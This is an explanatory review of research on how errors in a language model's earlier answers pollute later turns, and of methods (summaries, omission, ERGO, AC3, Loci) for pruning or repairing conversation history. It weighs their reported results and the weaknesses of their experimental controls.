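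Summaries also reduced repetition, because models that saw their full earlier answers tended to repeat them. One user asked why a training method for neural networks divides by a certain quantity, then asked whether this would slow learning when the data change. The model made eight points when it saw the full history, most of which answered the first question again, but when it saw summaries it made four points about the second question.

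The reliability of these comparisons depends on the judge, GPT-5. One of the researchers scored 80 of them by hand and agreed with GPT-5 on quality in 74. But GPT-5 also read the old answers, and may have rewarded replies that were consistent with them. When it saw only the user's messages, omitting the old answers often did as well as keeping the full history. However, a judge that can't see a draft can't tell whether the reply revised it properly. The judge had no sources in either setup, so a false date in a fluent reply could pass in both.

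### Context pollution

Context pollution occurs when errors, misreadings or habits in a model's earlier answers make its later ones worse. To estimate how common it is, Huang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 read 729 replies by GPT-5.2 in 150 WildChat conversations. Haiku flagged context pollution in 104 replies (14.3%), and in at least one reply in 39% of the conversations.

| What carried over from an earlier answer | Replies |
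|---|---|
| A storyline, assumption or task that the user had since changed | 39 |
| Wrong code, or code in the wrong language | 30 |
| A false fact | 27 |
| Rambling reasoning or habits of style | 6 |
| A misapplied formula | 1 |

(The categories add up to 103.) False facts account for about a quarter of the pollution and appear in 3.7% of all replies. In one case, Qwen3-4B wrote a paper on novels with child narrators and included *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale*, which both have adult narrators. The user then asked for an abstract of a text that mentioned neither book, and the model included both. It left them out when its earlier answers were omitted from the history.

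The 14.3% figure is rough. The researchers checked some of the flagged replies but give no error rate for Claude, the annotator. If Claude wrongly flagged 5% of clean replies, about a third of the 104 flagged replies would be false alarms.

In a control experiment, Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier answers with unrelated text of the same length and regenerated 96 of the flagged replies. Claude flagged none of the new replies, which they take as evidence that the content of the earlier answers, not their length, causes the errors. But this result was close to guaranteed, because an old error can't carry over from a history that no longer contains it. They also didn't regenerate the replies with the history unchanged, though that alone would have removed some of the errors by chance.

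*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) has better controls. It replays finished conversations in which the request arrives in pieces, and edits only the model's answers. Replacing answers with neutral text improved results by 0.069 when the text was short and by 0.068 when it matched the original length, so length mattered little. In a subset of tests with Qwen3-14B, editing one answer at a time also helped more than rerunning the conversation. Only some answers did harm, which supports choosing what to delete.

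It is hard to predict when keeping the full history will produce a better reply. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to do this, but its F1 score was only 0.61, and no single feature of a conversation was a statistically significant predictor. Using the classifier to decide when to keep the full history preserved 99% of the full history's performance but saved only 13% of the tokens.

### Starting again when the model becomes uncertain

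Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, use the model's own uncertainty to decide when to clear the history. After each reply, the software averages the entropy of the next-token probabilities over the whole reply and compares it with the previous turn:

ΔH = H(this turn) − H(previous turn)

If ΔH exceeds a threshold set separately for each model, the software resets the conversation. The model rewrites all the user's messages as a single request, then answers it in a new context with no history. The conversation continues from there, without the earlier answers. Each reset takes two extra calls.

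On Laban and Hayashi's benchmark, with each question split across several messages, ERGO raised GPT-4o's average score from 51.4 to 75.6, close to the 79.2 it scored when given the whole question at once. Resets alone probably can't explain the whole gain. GPT-4o triggered about one reset per 51 user messages, and a question took about six messages, so roughly one question in nine would have had a reset. Even if every reset had turned a complete failure into a success, the average would have risen by about 12 points, half the reported gain. The tasks were very different, so resets may have been more frequent in some of them than this average suggests. Khalid and colleagues also took the 51.4 from the original benchmark results instead of running that condition again, so differences in the set-up may have contributed to the gain.

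A rise in uncertainty is a plausible sign that a model has lost track of a request, but it is a poor way to detect a settled false claim. Chakrabarti found that uncertainty soon fades after a fabrication, so ERGO would not intervene when a model has confidently written "1921" three times.

### Rebuilding the request without reading the answers

A more elaborate method, AC3, rebuilds the request and also audits the model's earlier work. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) describes three steps, which run before the model replies:

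1. An analyser, which is a separate model call, reads the system instructions and the user's messages but none of the model's answers. It writes a single up-to-date description of the request, in which later messages override earlier ones.
2. A second call reads this description and the whole conversation. It lists what the earlier answers got right and where they depart from the request.
3. The software edits the context in one of three ways. "Augment" adds the analysis and leaves the old answers in place. "Reset" replaces the conversation with the description, the list of correct work and the user's latest message. "Rewrite" has a model compose a new context.

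Reset and Rewrite act only if the second step finds a problem, but when questions arrived in pieces, that step found one 94% to 99% of the time. The default version, Gated Reset, also leaves the first turns alone and allows at most three resets per conversation.

In the library project, the first step would produce something like "a short history of the library, for schoolchildren, without the architect". The second would notice that 600 words on planning disputes don't fit, and a reset would drop them. The reset might not remove the false date, though, because the audit compares the answers with the request, which doesn't give a date. The analyser could mark "opened in 1921" as correct and carry it into the new context with that label.

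The table gives the percentage of tasks that models completed. A dash means that no figure is available.

| | Code, 19 hard questions (GPT-5-mini) | Database, 25 hard questions (GPT-5-mini) | Database, all 107 questions (GPT-5.4-mini) | Telephone support with tools (GPT-5.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 16 | 4 | 56 | 68 |
| Assistant omission | 74 | 32 | 69 | 0 |
| ERGO | 44 | 12 | – | – |
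| AC3 Augment | 53 | 32 | – | 47 |
| AC3 Reset | 58 | 48 | 76 | – |
| AC3 Gated Reset | 64 | 39 | 74 | 58 |

The code score rose from 15.8% to 64.4% on questions chosen because the model usually failed them with the full history. On the complete set of 100 code questions, Reset raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 83% to 92%, which is a better guide to what a developer could expect. Simple omission also beat AC3 on the hard code questions. Omission has an unfair advantage in the first three columns, because the user's messages there always add up to the complete question.

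On mathematics, part of the apparent gain came from the analyser solving the problem. In a larger test with three models, 47% of the analyser's outputs contained the answer. On the remaining problems, accuracy was 2.6 points lower with AC3 than without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### An analyser that reads the answers

AC3's most useful finding for other pipelines is that most of the benefit disappeared when the analyser could also see the model's answers during the first step, extracting the request. These are the numbers of questions answered correctly with Augment, calculated from the published percentages.

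| | Mathematics (20) | Code (19) | Database (25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No analyser | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Analyser reads the user's messages | 16 | 10 | 8 |
| Analyser also reads the model's answers | 8 | 2 | 2 |

On mathematics and code, the analyser that saw the answers did worse than no analyser. The evidence is thin, since the difference was four questions in one case and one in the other, from single runs. The gap between the two analysers is much larger and appears in all three columns.

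Instructions didn't solve the problem. In a further test, the analyser saw everything but was told to trace each requirement to the user or the model and write the request from the user's requirements alone. It still did worse than an analyser that couldn't see the answers, although each test had only 7 to 13 questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues hid the draft from their fact-checker for the same reason. If a reviewer must judge independently, the software should withhold the earlier conclusions instead of asking the reviewer to ignore them.

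The audit may matter less than the clean description. In one run, the model solved more code and database questions with only the description added to the conversation than with both added.

Ordinary summaries didn't work as a substitute. On the 107 database questions, a model instructed to condense the history faithfully scored 53% with one call per turn and 48% with two, compared with 56% for the full history. It never pointed out an error in 340 summaries, so the summaries preserved the model's misreadings. *MT-OSC*, by Singh, Tu and colleagues, proposes condensing the history in the background, but a reimplementation for the AC3 experiments changed only 6 of the 107 conversations because most were too short to trigger it.

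This seems to conflict with the good results for one-sentence summaries in real chats, but a single sentence leaves little room for a misreading. Real users also often move on to a new request, where an old misreading does no harm. The two experiments measured different things too, since one checked whether answers were correct and the other relied on a judge's preference.

AC3 also did very well by that kind of measure. On WildChat, GPT-5-mini preferred Gated Reset's replies to those produced with the full history 84% of the time, and to those produced with omission 86% of the time. But GPT-5-mini had also written the replies and run the analyser. On a separate set of 51 replies by DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini again preferred Gated Reset to omission, while three other judges preferred omission.

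### When the history contains the evidence

Deletion fails on the test in the last column of the results table, where an agent handles support calls for a telephone company by running diagnostic tools and reading the results. Those results exist only on the agent's side of the conversation. Omission removed each result as soon as the agent had run the test, so the agent repeated its checks until it ran out of steps. Omission scored 0% on this test with all three models in the main comparison.

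AC3 avoided this collapse because its analyser records tool results, but none of its versions beat the full history with any model. The closest version, Gated Reset, scored 7 to 12 points lower. With 19 tasks and three runs of each, those gaps could be due to chance. The full history may also have contained little pollution to remove. One researcher read 11 failures by GPT-5-mini with the full history and found only one in which the agent was stuck on its own earlier mistake.

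A reset also loses correct material in ordinary conversations. One experiment inserted a true statement and a false one into the model's side of each conversation. Reset removed the false statement in 123 of 126 cases, but it also removed most of the true ones. Another experiment deleted naturally occurring passages one at a time to see which affected the final answer. Most made little difference, but a few made the answer noticeably worse or better. Of the 66 passages that the researchers could track, Reset kept five, none of them useful.

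So AC3 discards nearly everything the model wrote, without picking out the bad passages, and gains from a clean statement of the request. When the request doesn't contain everything the next reply needs, the pipeline has to find the specific error instead.

### Finding the misreading

*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) presents a method for this called Loci, which treats a conversation as a search for what the user wants, such as a particular flight, among a known set of candidates. Each exchange adds a constraint that rules some candidates out. If the user says "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records "before 6 p.m.", it has ruled out the right flight, and every later proposal will be wrong.

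Loci starts when the user rejects a proposal. It asks, for each remaining candidate, which recorded constraints would have to be wrong if this were the one the user wanted. Let ρ be the assumed chance that a recorded constraint is right. A candidate x gets a weight from each constraint i:

Lᵢ(x) = ρ if x satisfies constraint i, and (1 − ρ)q if it does not

Here q describes how likely the recorded mistake would be, and is 1 in the simplest version. Multiplying the weights for all T constraints by the candidate's prior probability p₀(x), then scaling the results so that they add up to 1, gives a belief b(x):

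b(x) ∝ p₀(x) × L₁(x) × L₂(x) × … × L_T(x)

The score of constraint i is the total belief in the candidates that it rules out:

cᵢ = sum of b(x) over every x that fails constraint i

Suppose the council wants a particular photograph of the library for the leaflet, and the archive has four. The assistant has recorded three constraints: the picture shows the outside, dates from before 1960, and includes people. Only photograph A satisfies all three, but the council rejects it. With ρ = 0.9, q = 1 and equal prior probabilities, the other three photographs compare as follows.

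| Photograph | Outside? | Before 1960? | People? | Product of weights | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Yes | No | Yes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 82% |
| C | Yes | No | No | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 9% |
| D | No | Yes | No | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 9% |

The score for "outside" is 0.09, because only D fails it. "People" scores 0.18, from C and D, and "before 1960" scores 0.91, from B and C, so the date is the likely mistake. Scores can add up to more than 1 because several constraints may be wrong at once.

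Two thresholds then determine what happens to the constraint with the highest score. If the score is below the lower threshold, the assistant keeps every constraint and continues. If it is above the upper threshold, the software removes the constraint without asking. If it is between the two, the assistant uses a turn to check the constraint with the user. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.9, the software would remove "before 1960", keep "people", whose score is under 0.2, and propose B. With an upper threshold of 0.95, the assistant would first ask whether the picture should be from before 1960.

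### How well Loci finds and repairs errors

Most of the tests used the game of 20 Questions, where the target was the user's hidden object. In one version, software planted errors by recording a constraint that excluded the right object. At the highest error rate, when each constraint had up to a 50% chance of being wrong, Loci's top-ranked constraint was in fact wrong in 74.4% of failed games. The figure was 62.8% for the best alternative, which counts the candidates that would explain the failure if only one constraint were wrong.

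Both figures look less impressive next to a random ranking, which scored 54.9%. Random ranking scored this high because a failed game at that error rate contained an average of 2.7 errors in about five constraints. Loci had an advantage over the counting method in conversations with several errors. When errors were rare, the two were about equal, and with exactly one error per game, counting scored slightly higher (73.7% to 71.9%).

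The next table gives the average number of extra turns needed after the first failure. The last column covers errors that Llama 3.1 8B made naturally while asking its own questions and interpreting the answers.

| | 20 Questions, planted errors | 200 bird species, planted errors | 20 Questions, natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start again | 63.8 | 428.4 | 41.8 |
| Counting method, checking every suspect | 13.5 | 23.8 | 21.0 |
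| Loci, checking every suspect | 12.0 | 21.9 | 12.0 |
| Loci, removing every suspect unchecked | 30.2 | 217.0 | 11.1 |
| Loci with both thresholds | 10.0 | 20.5 | 8.1 |

With natural errors, Loci needed 46% to 79% fewer turns than the best alternative, depending on the type of object. Part of that saving came from skipping checks, which the alternatives were not allowed to do. When Loci also had to check every suspect, it needed 35% to 50% fewer turns. Loci also needed 41% fewer turns than asking Llama to find its own mistakes. Llama had made the original misreadings and may have read the conversation the same way again.

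A wrong deletion does more harm when the assistant can't easily get the information back. With 200 birds to choose from, removing every suspect entry without checking took about ten times as many turns as checking. Morosini and colleagues found that removing without checking was the most efficient option in dialogues about hotels and restaurants, where one direct question recovers a lost requirement.

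Loci needs a list of candidates that includes the right one, a user whose wishes don't change, and a visible failure. The tests also assumed that users always answer checks correctly. The error in the library's opening date meets few of these conditions. It is a false fact rather than a misread request, and if the council doesn't know the true date, nobody will reject the leaflet. A contradiction with the council's minutes might serve as the failure signal, with the possible years as candidates, but Morosini and colleagues did not test Loci on factual claims.

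### Choosing what to keep

| Method | What the next call loses | Extra cost | When it is unsuitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence summaries | Exact wording, code and most details | One short call per answer | The user wants to edit an earlier answer |
| Last exchange only | Older instructions as well as older answers | None | An early instruction still applies |
| Assistant omission | All the model's answers | None | The user refers to an answer, or the answers hold tool results |
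| ERGO | All answers before a reset | Two calls per reset | As for omission, or the model is confidently wrong |
| AC3 Reset | Most of the answers, right or wrong | Two or three calls per analysed turn | Tool results matter, or the request is incomplete without the answers |
| Loci | Only the suspected constraints | A turn for each check | There is no list of candidates or no visible failure |

Keeping only the last exchange can lose early instructions, as a sliding window can. The other short histories keep the council's messages, including any mistakes in them. If the council itself wrote "1921", omission keeps the date, and ERGO and AC3 would write it into the rebuilt request.

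Deleting an answer also won't help if the model learned the wrong date in training, so for factual errors, editing the history is most useful after a gate has checked the claim. If the gate finds 1951 in the minutes, the next round could start from the council's messages, the corrected draft and the relevant page of the minutes, without the older drafts that contain 1921. This keeps both the text the council may want to edit, which omission would remove, and the evidence for the date, which a summary would lose.
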